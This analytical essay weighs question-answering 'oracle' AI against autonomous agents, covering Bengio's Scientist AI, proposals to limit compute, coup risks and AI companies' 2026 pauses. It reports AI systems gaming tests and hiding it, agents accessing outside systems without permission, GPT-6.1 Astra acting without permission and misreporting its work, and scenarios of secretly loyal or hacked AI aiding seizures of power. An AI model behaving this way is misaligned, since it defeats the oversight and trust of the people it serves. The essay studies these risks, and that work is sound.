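Bengio accepted in the interview that his earlier talks had put too much emphasis on AI without agency when the world was demanding agents. He now plans to offer the Predictor first as a guardrail for existing agents, and then to develop an agent with similar guarantees, which might take years.

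### Capability, cost and LawZero

Bengio develops the Scientist AI at LawZero, a non-profit where he is scientific director. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects it to cost about as much as an ordinary model of the same size, because it can use the same kinds of neural network, the same raw data and most of the same training methods. Only the form of the data and the training objective differ.

He also expects it to be more capable, because each step of its reasoning has to be consistent with the others and a model that learns causes should cope better when circumstances change. A model that has learned only that umbrellas and wet streets appear together might predict that banning umbrellas would dry the streets, a mistake it would avoid if it had learned that rain causes both.

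Wiblin doubted this, because companies would surely be investing in the method if it produced better AI. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that the companies were too focused on short-term survival to try a different approach. His reply is believable, but companies have copied one another's successful methods quickly, so a good demonstration should settle the matter. Until then, the claim that honesty doesn't reduce capability is a forecast by the system's designer.

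LawZero plans two demonstrations. In the first, it would train models with fewer than about ten billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would train a larger existing model further with the new objective, which costs less but loses the mathematical guarantee. However, Bengio's team found that the test scores of most freely available models fall after a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. A lower score in the second demonstration would therefore be weak evidence that training for honesty reduces performance.

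By the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. Bengio was negotiating with several governments and was fairly confident of reaching hundreds of millions soon, but he thought a full-scale model would take billions. Wiblin put the leading companies' resources at around $100 billion, nearly 3,000 times what LawZero had. LawZero can't win a race on its budget, and Bengio wants it to produce a convincing prototype that a company or a group of governments will pay to scale up.

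Wiblin pointed out that a leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to the project would fall behind if the project failed. A company that is already losing has less to protect. Bengio thought the first customers might be banks and armed forces, which can't tolerate an agent that occasionally does something disastrous. He also liked the idea that countries such as Canada and Britain, which can't match the largest companies at building the same kind of AI, might overtake them with a different kind, or at least gain some bargaining power.

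### Who would control it

Bengio now thinks a worldwide dictatorship by people who control advanced AI is probably more likely than AI escaping human control, partly because he believes he has found a way to prevent the escape. He would like several governments to control the most powerful systems together, under a treaty that commits them to develop AI safely, share its benefits and never use it to dominate anyone. Democracies would start, and other countries could join later.

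Wiblin objected that ten or twenty governments might agree to oppress everyone else, or that one of them might seize control of the system. He said that a company at least doesn't have an army. Bengio answered that the treaty would need clear commitments and that collective decision-making should still work if one member acts badly.

How well shared control works depends on what a bad member could do alone. Suppose each of ten governments independently has a 10% chance of turning authoritarian. The chance that six or more do, enough to outvote the rest, is about 0.015%, far lower than the 10% risk with a single government in charge. But the chance that at least one does is 65%. If any member could copy the model or seize the building that houses it, sharing control among ten governments would be more dangerous than leaving it with one. The coalition would need to divide physical control of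 the machines as carefully as the votes.

Fornasiere and colleagues write that access to the Scientist AI will have to be restricted and regulated. They are optimistic that the public could use it safely if users may ask only for facts and may not ask how an agent would behave. The second rule would stop someone from asking how an expert chemist in their position would make an illegal drug. It would also stop a trade union from asking how an employer will respond to a strike, or a small country from asking what its neighbour's army will do.

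If the people who run the system can ask such questions themselves, they get strategic advice while everyone else gets only factual information. Applying the rule to them too would spread power more evenly, but it would also remove much of the reason a government might pay billions for the system.

### Closing the gates to general agents

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) breaks artificial general intelligence down into autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers AI that combines high degrees of all three dangerous and wants governments to forbid it. He calls systems without this combination "Tool AI". Examples include a self-driving car, which is autonomous but can do little except drive, and a very capable oracle, which is general and intelligent but only answers questions. Aguirre thinks Tool AI could provide most of what people want from AI, including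 new medicines and stronger national defence.

He proposes four measures:

- Companies would measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI.
- Governments would set hard limits on both, so that no system becomes too powerful or works too fast.
- Developers of AI that combines all three properties would be liable for any harm it causes, even if they had been careful, while developers of more limited systems would have some protection from such claims.
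- The most dangerous systems would need strong proof of safety and control before anybody could build or release them, and lesser systems would face lighter rules.

Enforcement would start with the specialised chips used for advanced AI. Only a handful of companies make them, so governments could check where the chips go and require security features that limit what they can do, much as a phone can block unapproved software. This would be easier than inspecting every laboratory. It would also partly address the problem that an oracle can be converted into an agent, since a limit on computing power applies to both.

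Aguirre's proposed limit on computing power could also restrict oracles, since a superintelligent question-answering system might exceed it even without any autonomy. His proposal is therefore stricter than an oracle-only rule on computing power, but looser on agents, because it permits those that are narrow or weak enough to control.

Companies and countries are racing to build artificial general intelligence because they think it will make them powerful, but Aguirre argues that it "will absorb and seek power rather than grant it". In his view, a superhuman system would work too fast for its owners to supervise. They would lose power to it, either by handing over one decision after another to keep up with competitors or because the system took control itself. He therefore thinks an agreement on AGI could rest on self-interest, as the control of nuclear weapons does.

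Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, makes a similar case for tool AI. He has argued that the United States and China would each want to stop their own companies from building AI that nobody can control, to protect themselves, and could then press other countries to do the same. Bengio and colleagues drew on Tegmark's ideas when they divided agency into three parts.

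In the earlier calculation, an oracle made an agreement easier to keep by raising v, the value of honouring it. Aguirre's claim lowers D, the value of cheating. Suppose a government thinks it has only a 50% chance of controlling the agent it builds, so that D falls to 0.5 and r to 0.15. Even if v is only 0.4, inspectors need to catch only 29% of cheats to deter cheating. If the government puts its chance of control at 40% or less, cheating is worth no more to it than honouring the agreement, even without inspections.

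Much therefore depends on what governments believe. A president whose advisers tell him he has a 90% chance of keeping control will still see a lot to gain, and he may fear that his rival's advisers are equally confident. Aguirre expects major powers to react if they think an adversary is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. His argument is strongest for governments that already worry about their own AI, and by late 2026 several incidents and company pauses had given governments more reason to worry.

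A superhuman oracle that works as intended would grant power to its operator, because it has no goals and leaves every decision to the operator. The claim about absorbing power therefore doesn't apply to it either. A treaty that banned autonomous general AI but allowed unlimited oracles would still give states a strong reason to race. Aguirre's limits on computing power would slow that race, so he would need them even if everyone complied with the ban.

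He doesn't rule out more independent AI forever. He writes that people might eventually build something like a wise benefactor, but only after they have learned to do it safely and humanity as a whole has decided to.

### Objections to keeping AI a tool

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that developers can keep AI a tool just by wanting to. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers grow AI systems through training and don't design their behaviour piece by piece. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem, and users reported that it hid the trick. Anthropic hadn't asked for this, but the training rewarded any code that passed. Soares and Yudkowsky expect AI to become more driven and more like an agent as developers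 train it to solve harder problems.

Bengio agrees with much of this. He once showed a meeting of specialists in reinforcement learning, the method of training by trial and reward, a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil." He proposes to do without it, and the disagreement is about whether an AI can become good enough at hard problems without it. He would train the Predictor on records of what other agents, human or artificial, tried and what happened. Those records could teach it a great deal about which actions work.

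AlphaGo could not surpass people by learning from records of human games alone, and also had to learn from games against itself. A Predictor limited to other agents' records may be similarly constrained, at least in fields where nobody has yet made the useful attempts. If so, LawZero's small models might compare well with ordinary small models while a full-scale version fell behind the best agents.

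Soares and Yudkowsky also point out that companies build agents because customers and investors want them. This objection is hard to answer by building a better oracle. Bengio proposes offering a safer agent, and Aguirre proposes outlawing dangerous ones, so neither expects the market to favor oracles on its own.

A deeper objection is that an oracle is already an agent that acts through text, a view Genewein and colleagues take in *From AGI to ASI*. Bengio and colleagues accept that an oracle can be viewed this way, because people act on its answers. Users remember those answers even though the Scientist AI forgets each question. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking some questions as if nobody would read the reply, so that the AI can't take the reply's effects into account.

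That doesn't help when the effect of the answer is what matters. Bengio gave the example of asking a trusted AI who will win an election. If enough voters then back whichever candidate it names, either answer would turn out to be correct. The 2026 design lets the scaffolding choose between such answers by rules that people can inspect, and Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the answer that commits the least about the future. But in a close two-candidate election, any rule that produces a name also picks the winner, so whoever wrote the rule would have decided the election, perhaps without knowing it. The only neutral course would be for the oracle to decline to answer.

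## Who gains power when AI only gives advice: analyses from 2025 and 2026

An oracle might decide an election by accident, but an operator could also use its answers deliberately to gain power, as Bostrom had warned. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains in detail how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. It mostly concerns AI agents, so the applications to oracles below are inferences from it.

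### Three routes to a seizure of power

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms top human experts at the work a coup requires, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. A leader could demand AI that openly obeys him above everyone else. In one scenario, an army facing a dangerous rival hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict, so the robots carry out some of his illegal orders.

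The head of an AI company that had replaced its researchers with AI could also tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into its successor, until armies were using weapons that ran on software loyal to him.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that once AI does all AI research, there is a 40% chance that better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress in four months. That estimate assumes people aren't involved in the research, so an oracle project, whose staff have to start each experiment, would probably build a smaller lead.

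These routes can reinforce one another. In another scenario, the head of a government AI project fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. He asks for advice from an AI that only he can use, and it suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He later surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state. An oracle could have given him the same advice, but it couldn't have made the robots obey him.

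The scenarios are invented, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would attempt anything like them. They also acknowledge that coups have been rare in mature democracies, but argue that this record depends on something AI could remove.

### Why it matters that people can refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to deploy, resign or talk to journalists. Davidson and colleagues consider people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history. A leader with obedient machines no longer needs these people, so their reluctance no longer limits what the leader can do.

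One of their examples is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon left office within a year. Refusal can therefore work by leaving nobody to carry out a plan, or by warning everybody else.

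An oracle can't guard a palace, arrest a judge or sign a dismissal, so people still have to do these things and can refuse. But it can replace many of the people who help plan them. A president who wants to rule by emergency decree needs lawyers to find a legal basis, analysts to work out which officers would object, and writers to justify it to the public. Any of them might tell a newspaper before the plan is carried out. With an oracle, the president could do all of this work alone in an evening.

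An oracle also makes surveillance possible with fewer people. Davidson and colleagues note that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. If a security service attached a million intercepted messages to a question, an oracle could work out who was organising a protest. Officers would still have to collect the messages and make the arrests, but thousands of analysts would no longer need to know about the operation.

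### The three routes with an oracle

An oracle that answers only the president is in a sense loyal to him, but it doesn't give him an army. Open loyalty is therefore much less dangerous in an oracle than in a robot, unless the operator uses the oracle's designs to build machines that act on their own.

Restricting AI to advice changes who could attempt a coup. Davidson and colleagues worry about executives of AI companies as well as heads of state and military officials, because an executive with a robot workforce could manufacture an army. With only an oracle, the same executive would have excellent plans but no army to carry them out, only a few thousand employees who mostly write software. A head of state already commands armed forces. Oracle-only AI therefore favours rulers and generals over technology companies. It also leaves a ruler's subordinates with some bargaining power, since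 he can't replace them with AI.

A plotter who relies on AI soldiers has to trust them. Davidson and colleagues point out that if the AI were only pretending to be loyal, the coup might succeed, but the AI could then take power for itself. That outcome would fit Aguirre's claim that such systems absorb power. It is less likely when people hold the weapons, though an oracle could still mislead their commander.

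An oracle with a hidden loyalty could give its real master good advice and everyone else slightly worse advice. Davidson and colleagues describe an army in which most people consult the same AI adviser because it is the best available. A few officers hack it and have it tell everyone at once that their coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The officers who might have resisted do nothing. The adviser in this scenario only gives advice, so an oracle could play the same role.

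Officers probably couldn't detect the deception by questioning the oracle. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors who could inspect a model's training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Consulting several oracles would help if different projects had built them independently, but much less if every project had used the same system to write its software, since that system could have put the same bias into every oracle.

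The restriction does least to reduce the danger of exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues think a leader with exclusive access to AI could, for example, win elections by large margins, form alliances, find legal loopholes and dismantle checks on his power while appearing innocent. All of these depend heavily on good advice. But it isn't clear how much better an AI could be than the best human strategists, and a president with a brilliant plan may still face a hostile senate. Davidson and colleagues observe that politics seems to gain less than technical research from having more people work on it, so it is harder to guess what a vast AI workforce would achieve there.

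Exclusive access could also tempt a leader who had not intended to seize power. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader might consider a coup only after an AI with no built-in refusals told him it was the best way to achieve his goals and gave him a plan he could plausibly deny. An oracle could give this advice as well as an agent could.

Access can also be unequal when everybody uses the same model. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 model improved from about 20% to about 80% on a mathematics competition when it used more computing power to answer. An operator who gave their own questions far more computing power than the public's would get much better answers from the same model.

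### How far refusal protects against a plot

Suppose a plot needs k helpers, and each independently refuses with probability 2%. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.98ᵏ, which is 82% for ten helpers and 13% for a hundred. A plotter with an oracle would therefore ask it for a plan that needs few people and for help choosing those least likely to object.

Very small groups have carried out successful coups before. Davidson and colleagues list 150 soldiers who overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 who did the same in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. But these groups needed the rest of the armed forces not to intervene, so the outcome depended on the choices of many more people than took part.

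One refusal doesn't always stop a plan, as Nixon's order showed. If plotters need a hundred helpers and can replace up to five who refuse, they can still go ahead 98% of the time. One helper who warns the public could do them more harm than five who refuse quietly.

A more serious problem with the calculation is that people don't decide independently. They receive the same order, hear the same rumours and fear the same punishment. Suppose that in nine situations out of ten the order looks lawful and nobody refuses. In the tenth it looks plainly criminal, and each person refuses with probability 20%. Each person's overall chance of refusing is still 2%, but the chance that nobody refuses, given in the table, is very different.

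| Helpers needed | Each refuses independently, 2% | Each refuses independently, 1% | 2% on average, but everyone reacts to how the order looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 90% |

Needing more helpers hardly makes a plot more difficult if they all react to the same thing. The plotter mainly needs the order to look lawful, and an oracle could help him find a legal pretext, wait for a real emergency, or divide the work so that each helper sees only a harmless part. The hacked military adviser has a similar effect because it changes what every officer believes at once.

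Shared beliefs can also defeat a coup. According to Davidson and colleagues, soldiers in mature democracies stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A general who publicly refuses to take part can confirm that expectation for thousands of others. The number of people a plot needs may therefore matter less than whether those people can learn each other's views without relying on the plotter's oracle.

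### Whether an oracle could win over the helpers

In the table, cutting each person's chance of refusing from 2% to 1% nearly triples the chance that a hundred helpers all cooperate. Whether an oracle could reduce refusals this much depends partly on how persuasive it is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with unusually persuasive people in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations.

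In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than random members of the public did, 5.6 more than the top performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group that person came from.

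In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for the same charity raised it by less than 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage mainly to how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Conversations were more persuasive when they contained a larger number of checkable claims, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and reply length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

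An oracle's operator could use this ability by studying its advice and then doing the talking himself, much as 43 of the debaters did. They spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could easily be chance. The operator could also type out the oracle's words during a conversation, which would make him about as slow as the AI with the speed limit. That AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, and roughly twice as persuasive as a random member of the public.

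He would gain most by letting his officers question the oracle themselves. It could then write to thousands of them at once, at full speed, and still only be answering questions. Restricting an AI to answering questions therefore does little to limit its persuasiveness if the operator controls both the answers and who receives them.

These experiments are very different from talking soldiers into a coup. The participants volunteered for paid online studies, and the most any of them could give up was £1, whereas a soldier who joins a failed coup may go to prison. The human persuaders were also strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, and a soldier has comrades and commanders he has known for years. The researchers also tested only text, whereas a general can speak to his officers in person.

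The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading offers little protection against a plotter who needs his helpers for only one night. It is a greater obstacle for a leader who removes the checks on his power over several years, although he could have officials consult the AI every week. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

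### Agents for some and answers for others

A society could also give agents to some people and only answers to others. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways access to agents can be unequal: whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Somebody with enough agents can delegate thousands of tasks at once. People's agents can also compete directly with each other, for example in negotiations, where stronger agents have won better deals from weaker ones.

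An insurer with 10,000 AI agents could start disputing 10,000 claims on the same morning. A customer with an excellent oracle could produce a very good letter, but would have to send it, wait for the reply and ask the oracle what to do next. If the insurer also had only an oracle, fifty employees each sending twenty letters a day would need ten working days to start the same disputes. The insurer would still have an advantage, but a much smaller one. Restricting everybody to oracles would therefore narrow the gap between large organisations and individuals, while restricting only the public would widen it.

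Some countries could also be limited to oracles while others use agents. Sharp and colleagues expect that companies might sell foreign customers "export versions" of their agents with less ability to plan or act. A government could go further and allow only oracles to be exported, calling this a safety measure while keeping the agents for itself.

Oracles may also be easier to share fairly than agents. Sharp and colleagues point out that many people can use an AI model, but building a capable agent around one takes expertise and additional software. Some studies of earlier AI tools found that they helped less experienced workers most, but it is unclear whether this would continue once agents did whole jobs.

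Agents could, however, help people who struggle to act on advice. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to a certain level of help from autonomous AI. An agent could find the benefits a sick person qualifies for and complete the applications, whereas an oracle could only explain the forms. People with little time, education or energy would gain least from this explanation. These arguments are mostly conceptual, and Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have barely begun to measure how unequal access to agents affects people.

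Letting one office keep a powerful oracle to itself could be worse for everyone else than giving them mediocre agents. Suppose a president has the only superhuman oracle and the opposition has thousands of ordinary agents. The agents can search cases and file lawsuits all night, but they may still miss the gap in the constitution that the oracle found. The number of agents matters less when one good idea can decide the outcome, as it might in a constitutional crisis. An oracle-only rule could therefore make everyday life more equal and still leave a country exposed to a leader with better advice than anyone else.

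### Who may ask, and who checks the questions

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing different AI abilities with different people. Ideally, they think, everyone would have AI that is good at strategy, since it would rarely be catastrophic in public hands. They would give hacking ability first to those who defend important computers, and AI research ability to employees and outside auditors. They would keep weapons research from the public and have several government bodies supervise it. Where the public can't have a strategic ability, they want a wide range of trusted people, including legislators from several parties, journalists and foreign officials, to get the same access as the head of state.

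For an oracle, this would mean an opposition leader could ask how the president might abuse his emergency powers and which laws to change first. Both sides would need people to act on the answers, so neither could move at machine speed. But sharing access doesn't remove the power of whoever supplies the oracle. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive AI could influence a contest by deciding which positions the AI will argue for, even if both sides have equal access.

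Recording the operator's questions is a weaker measure, but it suits an oracle well because the operator gets only answers from it. If reviewers read a random 5% of the questions and a plot requires 40 revealing ones, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If the plot requires only three, the chance is 14%. Davidson and colleagues note that reviewing records afterwards helps mainly when a plotter needs many harmful answers. They also warn that some questions look suspicious only as part of a longer pattern, so reviewers who read isolated questions might miss a plot.

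Reviewers of an oracle's records have more time than reviewers of an agent's, because people still have to carry out the plan after the oracle has answered. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that AI should alert independent outsiders if anybody asks for help with a coup. A strict oracle couldn't send such a warning unprompted, so the project would have to pass the records to outsiders automatically or rely on an employee to pass them on.

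Requiring several people to approve a question can stop a dangerous answer before anyone reads it, but it also slows the project down. If two colleagues each need ten minutes to approve a question, a thousand questions a week take them more than 330 hours in total. Davidson and colleagues propose approval by several people for particular cases, such as using models without safeguards or running projects that need a great deal of computing power. The approvers also couldn't all share the same boss, party and fears, or they would be likely to all give in to the same pressure. Officials from rival parties would be a better choice than three of the president's advisers.

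Someone has to enforce each of these safeguards, and Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of them. They have more confidence in arrangements that no one can change alone. For example, a company's contract with the government could forbid certain uses of its AI, while the government inspects how the company uses the same system. The president would then need the company's cooperation to ask a forbidden question, and the company's chief executive would have to hide any forbidden questions of his own from inspectors. This arrangement fails if a single government project both builds the AI and supplies it to the state. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other dangers, and they would want legislators and courts to supervise it.

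Somebody must also decide what the rules mean in a crisis, when a president and a parliament may each accuse the other of a coup. A committee could do this, but Davidson and colleagues point out that if powerful AI always obeyed the committee, the committee could seize power itself. Courts are less dangerous because people would ignore a judge who claimed the right to run the country. If the AI were only an oracle, soldiers and officials could also ignore a corrupt committee, because controlling the oracle's answers wouldn't give the committee any troops.

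Davidson and colleagues hope that powerful people will agree to strong safeguards while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. Such an agreement becomes harder to reach once one of them has the best oracle, because that person knows who would lose from it and can ask the oracle how to avoid the agreement.

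## How AI companies restricted their own agents in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted some of their own agents after some of the two companies' agents had gone beyond their instructions in tests and accessed outside computer systems without permission. Competitors kept building agents, which Vinge and many later writers had expected to discourage such restrictions. Neither company turned its AI into an oracle, and most of the restrictions lasted only weeks, so they are a limited test of whether a leading project would give up autonomy in a race. But unlike the teams in mathematical models, both companies had customers and investors to lose.

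### A pledge that depends on the lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

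The new condition makes sense for a company that wants to stay ahead, since a pause longer than its lead would let a rival overtake it. But the policy no longer requires a pause when a rival is close behind, which is when the leader in the 2013 race model takes the most risk. Leads are also hard to measure, so a company that would rather not pause can usually find a reason to think its lead is small.

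In the summer of 2026, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A training environment is a simulated task in which a model practises by trial and reward. The pause therefore reduced the agents' practice but didn't stop finished agents from working for customers. Anthropic released an upgraded model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after the post, according to 9to5Mac.

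### OpenAI's summer pauses

OpenAI restricted more of its work than Anthropic did. In July, it withdrew a model that some of its staff were using for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* explains that a persistent model can solve harder problems but has more opportunities to do something nobody wanted. The company wrote new tests, added monitoring and gave users more control, then restored limited access.

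Later that month, OpenAI came close to an oracle-only rule for part of its research. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Models that could do neither could still answer questions. But OpenAI restored a more limited form of code execution "fairly quickly", then reviewed the remaining work case by case. Many of those projects were still waiting in mid-August.

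OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and held back its largest planned training run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. In *Path to Astra*, a September post, OpenAI said it had restarted the largest run on 28 August.

OpenAI gave something up to take these steps, which makes them more believable than a bare promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called them active and expensive, and "not mere cheap talk" if OpenAI honoured its statements. But he also thought the company was treating a deep problem as an ordinary engineering one.

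### The pause of September

On 25 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's decision to stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tools let the model do things such as search the web or execute code. OpenAI also permanently stopped training one model.

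The wording is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" describes only the inference, OpenAI stopped all training of these models, but if it also describes the training and evaluation, training without tools could continue. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not said which other models the pause covered, or whether it extended beyond tools that give internet access. The table compares the pause with an oracle-only project.

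| | Oracle-only project | OpenAI's pause |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from its most capable models, without tools | Allowed | Allowed, on the plain wording |
| Tool use by those models | Forbidden | Stopped |
| Training those models | Allowed | Stopped, wholly or in part |
| Agents built on other models | Forbidden | Allowed |
| When the restriction ends | Never | When the company trusts its safeguards |

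While OpenAI's customers kept their agents, its own researchers may have had something like an oracle for a few days. Even this is uncertain, because the company later spoke of resuming "internal inference" without mentioning tools.

OpenAI resumed training frontier models on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's count of 11 days, which starts from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first training run. It decided to stop everything else only later, so the wider pause may have been shorter. OpenAI had set two conditions for ending the pause, a confirmed repair and further security testing, and said it had met both.

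The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates OpenAI's announcement to 23 October, 22 days after training had restarted. A rival who believed the September statement could have spent those three weeks thinking that training was still paused. A visible pledge makes a race safer because rivals respond to it, but they can't respond sensibly without knowing when it has ended.

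OpenAI kept one restriction after the pause. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The models still have browsers, code and computer-use tools, but they practise in what Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes as an "offline world" of stored web pages. OpenAI intends to keep this rule until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget notes that it didn't specify those safeguards.

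An oracle project could train its model in the same way, since the practice takes place in a simulation. OpenAI says that training and most evaluation don't require the live internet. If that is right, the company gives up little by keeping the rule, because its agents can learn in a sealed copy of the web and then work on the real one. The rule limits where the agents learn, but the product customers get is still an agent.

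### One model held back, another released

On 28 September, three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. The decision was separate from the September pause, which OpenAI attributed to a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

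In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It was also better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up. These results are related because an agent that works around obstacles is more useful to its user, but one of those obstacles may be a limit the user set. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that "there's a trade-off".

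OpenAI could have removed the model's tools and released it as an oracle, which would have prevented the unauthorised tool use but not the inaccurate accounts. It chose instead to investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. This is some evidence that OpenAI saw little demand for a very capable model that could only answer questions, although such a model would also have competed with its own agents.

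The next day, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says the model is nearly as intelligent as GPT-6 Astra, its existing flagship, at a fifth of the price, and that this gives developers more room to build and run agents. Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra* lists web search, a code interpreter and computer use among the model's tools. Subscribers could use it in Codex, the company's coding agent, and in a product for professional work before they could use it in ordinary chat, which is the reverse of an oracle-only policy.

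GPT-6.1 Sol was safer than GPT-6 Sol, the model it replaced. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that it failed 4.3% of the time in a stress test of computer use, compared with 17.4% for GPT-6 Sol and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6.1 Sol costs about a seventh as much as Astra per computer task. For the price of 100 tasks on Astra, a customer could run 700 on GPT-6.1 Sol and, at the stress-test rates, would see about 30 failures instead of two or three, though everyday tasks should fail less often than a test designed to provoke failures. So a company can hold back its most autonomous model and still increase the total amount of work that agents do unsupervised.

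Shelving the model also affects who can use it. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users, so a model might fall short of it and still be good enough for the company's own staff. If OpenAI's researchers could use GPT-6.1 Astra while nobody else could, the decision would protect the public from the model's mistakes but increase the company's advantage over everyone outside it. Davidson and colleagues considered such exclusive access one of the main routes to a seizure of power.

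### Calls for everyone to slow down

By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which was the one step it could take alone.

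The replies were friendlier than the theory of AI races would suggest. ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, posted "Dario is right". But ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

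Agreeing with a call to slow down requires no sacrifice until somebody slows down, and Altman promised to match only inspection. None of these men offered to stop building agents. All of them could have taken up Bengio's proposal for AI without goals of its own, but they discussed the speed of development and who should oversee it.

Amodei went further in a second essay on 30 November, described in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He announced that Anthropic would postpone the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted stronger safeguards first, and that no incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than a hundred others were following. If security had not improved enough by January,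 the company would extend the delay.

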